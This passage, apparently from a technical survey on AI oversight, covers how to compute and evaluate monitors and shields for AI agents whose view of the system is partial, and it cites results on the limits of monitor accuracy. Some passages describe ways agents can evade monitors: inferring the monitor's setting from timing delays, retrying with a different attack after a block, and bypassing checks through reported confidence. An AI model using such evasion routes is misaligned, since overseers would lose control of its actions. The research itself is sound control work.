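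A designer who relies on the agent's ignorance also has to model everything the agent could learn. Suppose requests take slightly longer to return when the program is watching folder A. An agent that measures the delay can work out the setting, and the monitor's chance of ever finding the file falls from 1 back to 0. The agent's written reasoning might not show that it has noticed the delay. The analysis that assumes the agent sees everything is more pessimistic, but such a leak can't invalidate its guarantee.

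## What it costs to compute a monitor

A person can solve orders-old on paper because it has only six main states. A model of a real deployment may have thousands or millions, and whether a computer can solve it depends largely on what each party can observe. The table shows how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a monitor can reach a target, such as the completion of an authorised task, in a model with n states.

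| Who sees what | What the monitor must achieve | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and agent see everything | Reach the target in every play | P-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Monitor sees part, agent sees everything | Reach the target in every play, or with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Monitor sees nothing | Reach the target in every play | PSPACE | Argument below |
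| Both see part | Reach the target with probability 1 | 2EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and Doyen |
| Monitor sees part, chance replaces the agent | Reach the target with at least a given probability | Undecidable | Chatterjee and Doyen |

If the monitor sees everything, a computer can handle models with millions of states. Giving a monitor access to the engineer's channel therefore improves its decisions and makes its strategy easier to compute. Most designers face the case in the second row, where the monitor has a partial view and the designer assumes the worst about the agent.

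A monitor that sees nothing cannot react, so its strategy is a fixed list of moves. In orders-old, for example, "back up, then allow" wins. A computer can search for such a list one move at a time, storing only the set of states that are still possible, which takes one bit for each of the n states. The search therefore needs only polynomial memory, even though the list can be exponentially long. The problem is easier only because the monitor has fewer options, and it wins fewer games as a result, so the easier computation is no reason to blind a monitor.

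Modelling what the agent doesn't know can add a second exponential. With five states, one exponential gives 2⁵, or 32, and a second gives 2³², which is more than four billion. A designer should therefore first assume that the agent sees everything, and model its ignorance only if no monitor wins under that assumption. Requiring only some chance of success takes less computation. Chatterjee and Doyen list that problem as P-complete if the agent sees everything and EXPTIME-complete if both the monitor and the agent have a partial view.

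Even without an opponent, no algorithm can decide, for every model with hidden states and chance events, whether some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1/2. If there are two players and both see everything, the same question is in both NP and coNP. A designer can still compute a monitor and measure how often it succeeds, but no program can always determine whether a better one exists. Limiting the number of steps helps, because it leaves finitely many deterministic strategies to compare.

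### Why hidden information costs an exponential

Solving games with a partially informed monitor is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can solve every such game quickly. Reif first proved that these games are this hard, and Chatterjee and colleagues set out the details. The proof turns a long computation into a game in which the monitor must keep track of a memory it cannot see.

The computation runs on a machine with a tape of m cells, each holding 0, 1 or a blank. A head reads and rewrites one cell at a time. The monitor and its opponent take turns choosing the machine's next step, and the monitor wins if the machine reaches an accepting state. Deciding who wins is EXPTIME-hard.

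A game that stored the whole tape in its state would be far too large, because 40 cells have about 10¹⁹ possible contents. The proof stores a single cell instead:

1. The opponent secretly picks a cell k at the start. The state records k and the symbol in that cell, and the monitor sees neither.
2. Whenever the monitor chooses a step, it must declare which symbol is under the head and which symbol is in the cell the head moves to next.
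3. If a declaration about cell k is wrong, the play enters a sink state and the monitor loses.
4. The monitor sees every step the opponent chooses, so it can keep its own record of the tape.

The monitor doesn't know k, so a wrong declaration about any cell could lose the game. To be certain of winning, it has to work out the whole tape from the steps so far and declare every cell correctly. But the game's state includes only the head's position, k and one symbol, so 40 cells give 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 combinations, multiplied by a factor for the machine's own instructions. No algorithm can solve all such games in polynomial time, because it would also solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which is impossible. Randomising doesn't help the monitor, because any false declaration has some chance of being about cell k.

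This proof is about the hardest games of a given size, and real oversight problems may be easier. But designers usually start from a list of facts. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of possible belief supports grows exponentially with the number of states. Twenty hidden yes-or-no facts produce 2²⁰, or about a million, states. Any non-empty set of those states could be a belief support, so the number of possible supports has 315,653 digits, and adding one more hidden fact roughly squares it.

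Most of these sets may never arise. Suppose the 20 facts never change and the monitor can learn them only by querying one at a time. Each fact is then known true, known false or unknown, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, reachable sets. If each request also depends on just one fact, and the requests don't compete for the same deadline, the designer can solve 20 separate games with three sets each. The methods that reduce computation in practice rely on this kind of structure.

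### When the requirement is a formula

A result in Kupferman and Vardi's *Synthesis with incomplete information* (1999) seems to contradict these findings. They studied controllers whose requirements are formulas of temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and found that imperfect information does not increase the computational complexity of synthesis. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, synthesizing a controller is EXPTIME-complete for one such logic (CTL) and 2EXPTIME-complete for a richer one (CTL*), whether or not the controller sees everything.

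Kupferman and Vardi measure the computation required against the length of the formula. A short formula can describe an enormous game, so their algorithm has to deal with the size of that game even when nothing is hidden. Chatterjee and colleagues instead start from an explicit list of states, so n already includes the size of the game and the extra computation due to hidden information becomes visible.

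Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, study formulas about sessions that end. Their problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete, with or without hidden inputs. Their method keeps one formula describing what the rest of the session must satisfy, whatever the hidden inputs have been so far. This formula is always a logical combination of parts of the original requirement, and n parts have at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ combinations that differ logically. The method therefore avoids the third exponential that could arise in an older method, which built a machine for the formula and then tracked sets of its states.

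Hidden information still makes the controller's job harder. In an example by Alon and colleagues, a controller sees an input i but not an input u, and it chooses an output o:

- If u is on at the last step, o must have matched i at some step.
- If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some step.

A controller that sees both inputs, i and u, can finish in one step. One that sees only i needs an extra step because it has to satisfy both conditions. If i is off, it keeps o off to match i, then turns o on in the next step.

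Kupferman and Vardi's result is less encouraging for a designer than it sounds. Hidden information doesn't increase the worst-case computation for formulas because that computation is already very large when the monitor sees everything.

### Several monitors with different views

A company might have one monitor that reads the agent's messages and another that checks its commands. If the two always share everything they see, they act as a single monitor. Without full sharing, the problem of computing them can become undecidable. Chatterjee and Doyen note that this is true even for two players on the same side who only have to reach a target or stay safe. Pnueli and Rosner showed undecidability for systems of separate components in 1990.

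An algorithm for a single monitor can track the states that the monitor cannot rule out. When there are two monitors, the best move for the first depends on what the second will do, which depends on what the second has seen and what it expects the first to do, and so on without end.

The tape game shows how this can make a problem undecidable. With one monitor, the tape needs a fixed length because the state stores positions on it. With two monitors that cannot communicate, the opponent can question each about the computation and compare their answers. The state no longer has to store a position, so the tape can be unlimited. The game can then simulate any program, and deciding who wins would require deciding whether that program halts.

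The problem is decidable when the monitors' information is nested, meaning the monitors can be ordered so that each one observes everything the next one does. Each monitor can then compute what information the less-informed monitors have and how they will act. A designer can arrange this by copying the message monitor's inputs to the command monitor, without copying anything in the other direction.

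Rudie and Willems's polynomial-time test for two supervisors is consistent with the undecidability result. Their supervisors must permit all acceptable behaviour and nothing else, so the test doesn't involve choosing among different plans for the pair.

Designers can also accept a method that may miss a workable plan. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) have a person describe safe behaviour for the whole group of agents. Software then turns the description into a separate shield for each agent. Each shield tracks the situations that fit what its agent has seen, and has to work without information about what the other agents will choose.

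Suppose two monitors guard the only two copies of a database, and at least one copy must survive. Either monitor can safely allow a deletion as long as the other does not. If both have "allow" on their lists of permitted moves, they may use it at the same moment, so the designer has to give "allow" to one monitor and make the other block every deletion. Yang and Yoshida's software makes this kind of choice automatically by picking lists that permit as many combined moves as possible.

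They tested the shields on robots that moved at random around small grids. Two robots without shields collided in 72.7% of runs on a grid with nine obstacles, while robots with shields never collided. How often they reached their targets depended on what they could see:

| Robots | How far each robot sees | Both or all reached their targets | Shield ran out of safe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
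| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Nothing around it | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

With a stricter shield, the robots always had a safe move, but they mostly stayed where they were. Two robots with this shield reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

### Costs that add up over time

Some requirements limit an average, such as a company's average cost of inspections and undetected faults over an unlimited time. Researchers call games with such objectives mean-payoff games. In *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation*, Hunter, Pauly and colleagues (2018) prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a player with partial information can meet the limit. Such a player may also need infinite memory.

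Their example of infinite memory works like an inspection schedule. At each step, the monitor either waits or inspects. While the system is healthy, waiting adds no penalty and inspecting adds 1. The opponent can introduce a hidden fault at the start or during any inspection. Each step of waiting then adds 1 to the penalty until the next inspection. That inspection fixes the fault permanently, and the total penalty falls by 1 at every later step. The monitor has to keep its long-run average penalty at zero or below.

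A monitor with finite memory can't do this. If it ever stops inspecting, the opponent introduces a fault at the last opportunity, and the average cost approaches 1. If it never stops, its schedule eventually repeats, and the inspections keep the average cost above zero. The monitor can win by waiting one step before the first inspection, two before the second, and so on. After 100 inspections, 5,150 steps have passed and the average cost is about 0.02. The average keeps falling towards zero, and the monitor still fixes any fault eventually. But counting ever-longer waits takes unlimited memory. A company that could tolerate an average cost of 0.01 would need only a fixed schedule of one inspection every hundred steps.

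Hunter and colleagues also identify classes of these games that an algorithm can solve. In one class, the solver can stop a play when a situation repeats and judge the winner by the payoff of the resulting loop. Finding the winner of a game in this class is EXPTIME-complete, and checking whether a game belongs to the class can be harder still. A broader class is also solvable, but no algorithm can always tell whether a game belongs to it.

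It can also be undecidable whether a monitor can meet a requirement with probability 1 when the requirement is about what happens infinitely often. Chatterjee and Doyen report that the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if the agent sees everything and both the monitor and the agent use strategies with finite memory. Real monitors and agents have finite memory, so a designer loses little by assuming it.

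### Searching for some of the winning sets

A shield needs only a collection of belief supports that contains the starting support and that the monitor can stay inside while it works towards its goal. The collection doesn't have to include every support from which the monitor could win. Junges and colleagues search for such a collection without building the full game of supports.

Their method uses a constraint solver to search for a simple strategy that chooses moves from the current observation alone. If the solver finds one that wins from some set of states, the method records that set as winning. In later rounds, a strategy also succeeds if it reaches a recorded set, because the monitor can then switch to the earlier strategy. Several simple strategies can therefore combine into one that uses memory. The search ends when the solver finds nothing new.

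Junges and colleagues compared this search with a standard solver that used a compressed description of the full game. Both ran on one core of a laptop, limited to 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The tasks involve robots on grids. In Rocks, for example, a robot must collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones, and it can first examine a rock from a neighbouring square.

| Task | States | Possible belief supports | Search | Solver on the full game |
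|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, smaller | 331 | 350,000 | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, larger | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | Out of time |
| Refuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 s | Out of memory |
| Avoid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | Out of time |
| Obstacle, smaller | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, larger | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | Out of memory |

The solver on the full game finished only three of the twelve tasks in the experiment, while the search finished all of them.

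The number of supports depends more on how many states look alike than on how many states there are. One version of the Evade task has 4,232 states and 2,202 different observations, which leaves about 10⁸ possible supports. The Obstacle task has ten times as many supports because its 37 states share only four observations. Giving an AI monitor new information that splits a large group of look-alike states could therefore save more computation than removing many states it can already tell apart.

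The search can miss winning sets. A shield built from an incomplete collection is still safe, but it may forbid moves that are fine. If the search finds no strategy, that doesn't prove that none exists. Stopping at the first strategy that wins from the start saves time (40 seconds instead of 745 on the Avoid task) but gives the agent less freedom.

### Simpler models and smaller parts

Building the model can take more work than solving it. The designer can leave out the probabilities when using Carr and colleagues' 2022 shields, which depend only on which transitions are possible. If a backup job starts failing once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a thousand, the same shield still works. But leaving out the probabilities doesn't reduce the number of belief supports.

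Dividing the system makes a monitor easier to compute. In 2025, Carr and colleagues split grid tasks into regions and computed a shield for each region with the same solver they used for whole tasks. Each region also includes the states just across its border. If the task's goal lies outside a region, the region's own goal is to cross into a neighbouring region from which a path leads to the task's goal. The computer can work on all the regions in parallel.

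| Task | States in the whole task | Time for one shield | States in a part | Total time for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Out of time | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, medium | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, large | 4,609 | Out of time | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, large | 49,235 | Out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

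Splitting doesn't help with the smallest tasks, but it helps more as tasks get larger. Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier approaches could. Their timings show a smaller gain in the number of states. The largest Intercept task they solved in parts had about five times as many states as the largest they solved whole, which had 9,690.

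A company could similarly compute one shield per database or code repository if actions on one don't affect the others. The split has to follow real boundaries. Dividing orders-old by its hidden fact doesn't do this, and it could leave the monitor with no permitted move.

### Building the game only as needed

A solver can also start looking for a winning strategy before it has built the whole game. In orders-old, once it finds that backing up and then allowing the deletion always works, it doesn't need to compute which sets could follow a query.

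Alon and colleagues combine this idea with their compact formulas, and their program adds each new situation only when the search reaches it. They compared it with two earlier programs, allowing 90 seconds per problem. On three families of problems designed with hidden inputs, their program was between 28 and 127 times as fast as the better of the two. On families from a synthesis competition, where they hid a random half of the inputs, the speedup ranged from about 5 times to nearly 7,900 times.

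Most of this gain came from the compact way of building the game. Alon and colleagues' program was still much faster than the earlier programs when it built the whole game before solving it. Solving the game during construction sped the program up by a further factor of 1.2 to 16.5, depending on the family. This speedup is largest when the solver finds a winning strategy early. To prove that no monitor can win, the solver may have to explore much more of the game.

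### Learning a monitor and then checking it

Checking a finished monitor can take much less computation than finding one. Suppose a monitor has m memory states, the system has n states, and the monitor must never let a violation through. A computer can run the two together and search at most m × n pairs of states for a reachable violation, which is 500,000 pairs if m is 500 and n is 1,000. A designer could therefore let a learning algorithm or a language model propose the monitor, as long as the result is a small program with a known set of memory states. A language model acting as the monitor has far too many internal states for this check.

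Checking becomes harder if the monitor has to judge probabilities. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) considers systems that move randomly between hidden states. The monitor must raise an alarm when the probability that the system is in a dangerous state, given the observations so far, exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, a car's sensor cannot tell whether the road is icy or the car has left it. After one dry reading and one icy reading, the chance that the car has left the road is 10%. After a second icy reading, it is 59%. With a threshold of 25% and at most three readings, a correct monitor can raise the alarm after two icy readings in a row, without calculating any probabilities while it runs.

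Deciding whether such a monitor is correct for sequences up to a given length is coNP-complete. If the monitor is wrong, a single sequence of observations that it misclassifies is a short proof of the error. A computer can check one sequence quickly, but there may be too many to check them all.

In Van der Maas and Junges's method, a learning algorithm proposes a monitor, and a verifier searches for a sequence that the monitor misjudges. The learner corrects each mistake until the verifier finds no more. On a refuelling task, the verifier took 6 seconds to show that a monitor with 31 memory states missed no alarm in about 10²² possible sequences. An airport task with a 394-state monitor took 1,257 seconds. Longer sequences can take far more time to check, even in a tiny system. In the icy-road example, checking one monitor for false alarms took less than a second for 10 readings and 1,246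 seconds for 25.

The learner was less reliable when it checked its proposals with up to 100,000 random sequences instead of the verifier, producing monitors that missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. A rare but dangerous sequence may never appear in a random sample. Accepting either answer as correct near the threshold made the verified monitors two to five times smaller. All of these guarantees assume that the system follows fixed probabilities, so they don't cover an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the monitor.

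## Monitors that are allowed to make mistakes

Suppose the monitor for orders-old can only allow or block, and nobody can show it the engineer's message. No monitor can then be both sound and useful, but the company may still prefer one that is usually right to one that approves everything. The minimum error rate of such a monitor depends on how much acceptable and violating requests differ in what it can observe.

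Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the monitor's observations when a request is acceptable, and P₁ the distribution when it is a violation. Suppose the monitor allows a request whenever its observation falls in some set A. It then allows a fraction P₀(A) of the acceptable requests and blocks a fraction 1 − P₁(A) of the violations. The average of these two fractions is its balanced accuracy:

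½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) takes for any set A. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

A monitor reaches this limit if it allows exactly the observations that are more likely in acceptable cases than in violating ones. Randomising can't raise the limit, because a random monitor's balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of deterministic monitors. At a distance of 0, no monitor does better than a coin flip, and at a distance of 1, an ideal monitor makes no mistakes.

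Suppose agents ask to delete 1,000 databases, and engineers have authorised 900 of the deletions. The monitor can't read the engineers' messages, but it can see whether a log records a finished migration. The log records one for 80% of the authorised deletions and 30% of the unauthorised ones.

| Log entry | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 720 | 30 |
| Absent | 180 | 70 |

The distance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 75%. The monitor achieves it by allowing a deletion only if the log entry is present, which causes 180 false blocks and 30 misses.

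Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how common violations are or how harmful each kind of error is. A monitor that approved everything would make 100 errors, while one that blocked only the requests without a log entry would make 210. Blocking those requests prevents 70 misses but causes 180 false blocks, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false block. Blocking the remaining requests as well prevents 30 more misses but causes 720 more false blocks, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 24 times as harmful. Losing the only copy of a database could easily be that much worse than a delay, in which case the best allow-or-block monitor would block every deletion.

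### Trading false blocks against misses

For any miss rate the company is willing to accept, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. Ray calls the resulting curve a frontier and uses a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show how a monitor reaches it. The monitor ranks observations by how much likelier they are in violations than in acceptable cases, and blocks from the top of the ranking down. It may have to randomise at the cut-off. In the log example, the frontier includes these rules:

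| Rule | Misses (out of 100) | False blocks (out of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 |
| Allow if the log entry is present | 30 | 180 |
| Allow a random third of the requests with a log entry | 10 | 660 |
| Block everything | 0 | 900 |

A more capable model, or a vote among several models, cannot do better than this with the same log entry. Ray also warns against comparing monitors by a single summary score. Three of the judges Ray tested on AgentDojo had almost the same score but visibly different error rates in the range where false blocks are rare.

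A similar limit applies to a monitor that can investigate before it decides. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider an action that is acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another. Let β be the probability that the monitor refuses the action in the first situation, and α the probability that it admits anything unacceptable in the second. Let δ be the total variation distance between what the monitor learns in the two situations. They prove that

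α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor admits the action in the first situation with probability at least 1 − β. Moving to the second situation changes the probability of any decision by at most δ, so the monitor admits the action there with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Admitting it there is an error, so this probability is at most α, and therefore α + β + δ is at least 1. In the log example, the error rates of 30% and 20% and the distance of 0.5 add up to exactly 1. If every possible investigation gives the same results in both situations, δ is 0, and more time doesn't help.

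Wan and colleagues point out that a system can be safe without resolving the ambiguity. The designer can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, or the monitor can allow only actions that are acceptable in both situations, like the backup in orders-old. If no such action exists, the monitor can hand control to a fallback that somebody has already checked.

### How much of the evidence language models use

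The limit on balanced accuracy applies to an ideal monitor that knows both distributions. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how far language models fall short of that limit. In Xu's tests, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a piece of personal data, such as a delivery address. The assistant either gives that customer's own data or leaks another customer's. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it.

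Xu controlled the distance exactly. To make it 0, a program drew two values of the same kind at random and flipped a coin to decide which customer owned which, so correct and leaked answers looked alike. To increase it, the program replaced a fraction of the leaked values, equal to the desired distance, with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address.

An earlier version of the test used handwritten values, and two leading language models wrongly classified the leaks as impossible to recognise from a single exchange. In 25 of the 28 pairs of values that Xu could compare, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one. Three of Xu's findings no longer held after the correction.

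Nine models took the corrected test, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a distance of 0, they all scored about 50%, which is the best possible. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program that compared each answer with a list of valid values scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. The more capable models did not clearly score higher, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between capability and score. None was among the strongest models of 2026, so current models may come closer to the limit.

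Much of the shortfall disappeared when Xu added one instruction telling the models to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested field. This raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8% at a distance of 1 but left them at chance at a distance of 0. The models could mostly recognise a blood group given in place of an address, but they often didn't check unless told to.

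A monitor also can't use a difference it has no way of knowing about. In a control test, every leak showed one valid value that the program chose in advance. The distance was still 1, but the models scored 49.8%, because nothing they knew about addresses or blood groups made that value suspicious.

Ray's pairs of identical AgentDojo calls also show that some models fail to use decisive evidence. When the judges could see whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated it as riskier in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest. A judge with half a billion parameters gave both calls the same score in every pair.

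### Comparing two runs

At a distance of 0, a single exchange contains no evidence of a leak, because the leak is a hyperproperty and shows only when somebody compares executions. A monitor can create the missing evidence by running the same request again with different data for the other customers. Xu tested whether models need the second run, an explicit rule for comparing the two, or both:

| What the monitor has | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
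|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models imagined the second run, their answer matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They usually repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu also let them answer that they could not verify the exchange, which was the correct answer, they chose it only 12.6% of the time.

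The second run's success did not carry over to every kind of violation. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. Two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. Two of seven models also lost up to 39 points of accuracy as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. A designer would have to test each monitor on the violations and session lengths it will be used on.

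Real models also reword their answers from one run to the next, so a monitor has to decide which differences to ignore. Xu compared a narrow monitor, which looked only at the requested value, with a broad one that looked at the whole answer:

| Monitor | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere in the answer | Clean exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
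| Broad | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Xu also derives how this trade-off depends on the number of places, or channels, where a leak could appear. Suppose there are m channels, a leak is equally likely to appear in any of them, and each varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that watches s channels and blocks if any of them differs has a balanced accuracy of

½ [1 + (s/m)(1 − q)ˢ].

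If q is 10%, the best choice is to watch 9 or 10 channels, however many more there are. This gives 67% with 10 channels in total, but only 52% with 100. The designer can do better by lowering q, for instance by comparing the meaning of a field instead of its wording. The monitor will still miss a leak in a channel nobody thought to watch, however many times it repeats the run.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

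An error rate measured on recorded sessions can be wrong once the monitor starts blocking, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray proves that no amount of data from unblocked sessions can determine how much this changes the error rate. The proof uses two agents that behave identically until the monitor blocks them.

Suppose, for illustration, that two agents each make a first request that is unauthorised 10% of the time, and the monitor can't tell when. If the monitor allows it, the next request is always acceptable. If the monitor blocks it, the first agent moves on to something harmless, while the second makes a new request that is unauthorised half the time. A monitor that must never miss a violation has to block both agents' first requests and the second agent's new request. It wrongly blocks an average of 0.9 requests per session with the first agent and 1.4 with the second.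 Recordings of sessions with no blocks would look the same for both agents.

Ray then ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks with attacks planted in them, using two judges as monitors. There were 949 sessions in each condition:

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

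The judges used different thresholds, so this isn't a comparison of their quality. On one group of tasks, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, but the stricter judge still cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray also compared 389 sessions one by one, with and without each monitor. The stricter judge stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only when it was running, because the blocked agent then carried out a different attack. For the more lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be due to chance variation between runs, which Ray reduced but did not eliminate.

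A monitor can make fewer mistakes if it remembers what it has blocked. In a small model by Ray, 40% of first requests get a high risk score, and 80% of those are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. An allowed request ends the session, and a blocked agent makes one more request. This second request gets the same score in every session, but the probability that it is a violation is 60% if the first request scored high and only 2% if it scored low.

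If the company accepts a 5% chance of a violation per session, a monitor with memory must make an average of 0.551 false blocks. A monitor that knows only the current score and whether this is the second request must make 0.863, and one with a fixed threshold must make 1.137. The best rule always blocks a high-scoring request and the retry that follows it. In about 65% of sessions, it also blocks a low-scoring first request and then allows the retry.

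Repeated attempts can raise the chance of at least one error even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the monitor. Suppose a monitor wrongly admits each unacceptable request with probability 5%. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if the errors are independent, it admits at least one of ten such requests with probability 40% and at least one of fifty with probability 92%. If the errors are related, the probability for ten requests can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

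The proposed remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The agent can then do harm at that step only if the set contains an unacceptable action, no matter how many proposals it makes or what it knows. The monitor can safely let the agent's suggestions shrink the set, but a rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence would let a hostile agent bypass the monitor.

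### Setting a threshold from examples

The frontier depends on probabilities that a company rarely knows. Conformal calibration, a method from statistics, uses past violations to set a threshold that limits the miss rate without requiring those probabilities. Ray applies it to a judge that gives each request a risk score:

1. Collect n known violations and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate δ, and let k be (n + 1)δ rounded down.
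3. Take the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every request that scores at least that much.

The guarantee assumes that the next violation is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 violations is equally likely. The new violation's score is then equally likely to have any rank among them. The monitor misses the violation only if its score is among the k lowest, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), and therefore at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge gives some violations very low scores, so the threshold blocks many acceptable requests.

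If δ is smaller than 1/(n + 1), then k is 0 and the monitor blocks everything. A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 examples, and a target of 1% needs 99. Ray had 35 violations in the AgentDojo data and used about half of them for calibration, so at a target of 5% the rule blocked every request for all 23 judges tested. At a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

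Long sessions need more data. If a company wants at most a 5% chance of a miss in a session of 20 requests, it can allow a 0.25% chance per request, which takes at least 399 calibration examples. It can instead calibrate on complete sessions, if these are exchangeable with future ones. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this for agents that retrieve information and use tools, and notes that several moderate risks can add up to a serious one even if the final answer looks acceptable.

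The guarantee is also an average, which can hide failures in rare cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice, where errors in the recipient or account number matter most. Suppose 95% of violations are easy to detect, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other 5% involve a changed account number, and the monitor misses 80% of those. The overall miss rate is 4.95%, which meets a 5% target. The paper's remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of field, which requires enough examples of each.

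An error rate averaged over all requests is also a poor guide to the error rate among those the monitor lets through. In a synthetic test in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a method with an error limit of 10% acted wrongly on 4.2% of all items, but 14.7% of the actions it took were wrong. Another method in the same comparison made no errors because it refused every item.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet for an AI agent. A new version of the agent, an attacker, or the monitor's own refusals can change which violations occur. The company can recalibrate after a change, but until it has new examples, it has only a measured error rate, not a guarantee.

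### Allowing only what is probably safe

A shield computed from belief supports can be too strict to use. For such cases, Scarbro and Mangal propose a shield that allows an action if it is probably safe, using probabilities that the designer knows only approximately.

In the 1,000-deletion example, 96% of the deletions with a log entry are authorised (720 of 750), so a monitor that requires a probability of at least 95% would allow them. But suppose the designer estimated from limited data how often the log entry appears, and the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 85% for authorised deletions and from 20% to 40% for unauthorised ones. The probability that a deletion with a log entry is authorised then lies between 94.4% and 97.5%. An interval-based shield uses the lowest plausible value, 94.4%, so it blocks these deletions.

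In a longer session, the shield carries the whole range of plausible beliefs forward and updates it after each observation. In Scarbro and Mangal's numerical example, the probability that the system is in the safe state is between 40% and 60% before a favourable reading and between 54% and 87% after it. With many states, the exact range becomes too complicated to compute, so the method encloses it in a larger, simpler one. The larger range may make the shield block an action that the exact range would allow, but never the reverse.

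The guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which the designer can make likely by collecting enough data. It also weakens with every step. If each action is safe with probability at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, the shield would have to require about 99.5% at each step.

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shields on their taxiing aircraft and on a robot avoiding obstacles, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures:

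| Task | Shield | Failed | Ran out of permitted moves | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Single estimate of each probability | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Aircraft | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Robot | Single estimate of each probability | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Robot | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Robot | Belief supports | 1–2% | 98–99% | Almost none |

The intervals reduced failures in both tasks, but in the robot task mainly by stopping more runs. In a third task, where the sensors almost identified the state, every shield that could be computed finished 97% to 99% of runs safely. In a fourth, with 344 states, the interval method was too slow to use.

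They also compared their interval-based shield with one that used conformal calibration, on a different set of aircraft data. The conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but ran out of permitted moves in 85.5%. The interval-based shield failed in 32% and ran out of permitted moves in 46%.

### Becoming more certain over time

When a system keeps producing evidence, a monitor that can wait may become almost certain whether the system has gone wrong. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) studies systems that move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce an observation in each state. Such a system eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves, and the designer labels each of these sets good or bad.

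They call a system monitorable if, for every error rate above 0, some monitor stays below it in both good and bad runs. They prove that this is possible exactly when the total variation distance between the complete, infinite sequences of observations in good and bad runs is 1. A computer can check this in polynomial time. (A 2011 paper that Sistla co-wrote had wrongly said that no algorithm could decide the question.)

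Suppose a healthy service responds slowly to 40% of requests and a compromised one to 60%. For a single response the distance is 0.2, so the best balanced accuracy is 60%. A monitor that goes by the majority of the responses does much better as they accumulate:

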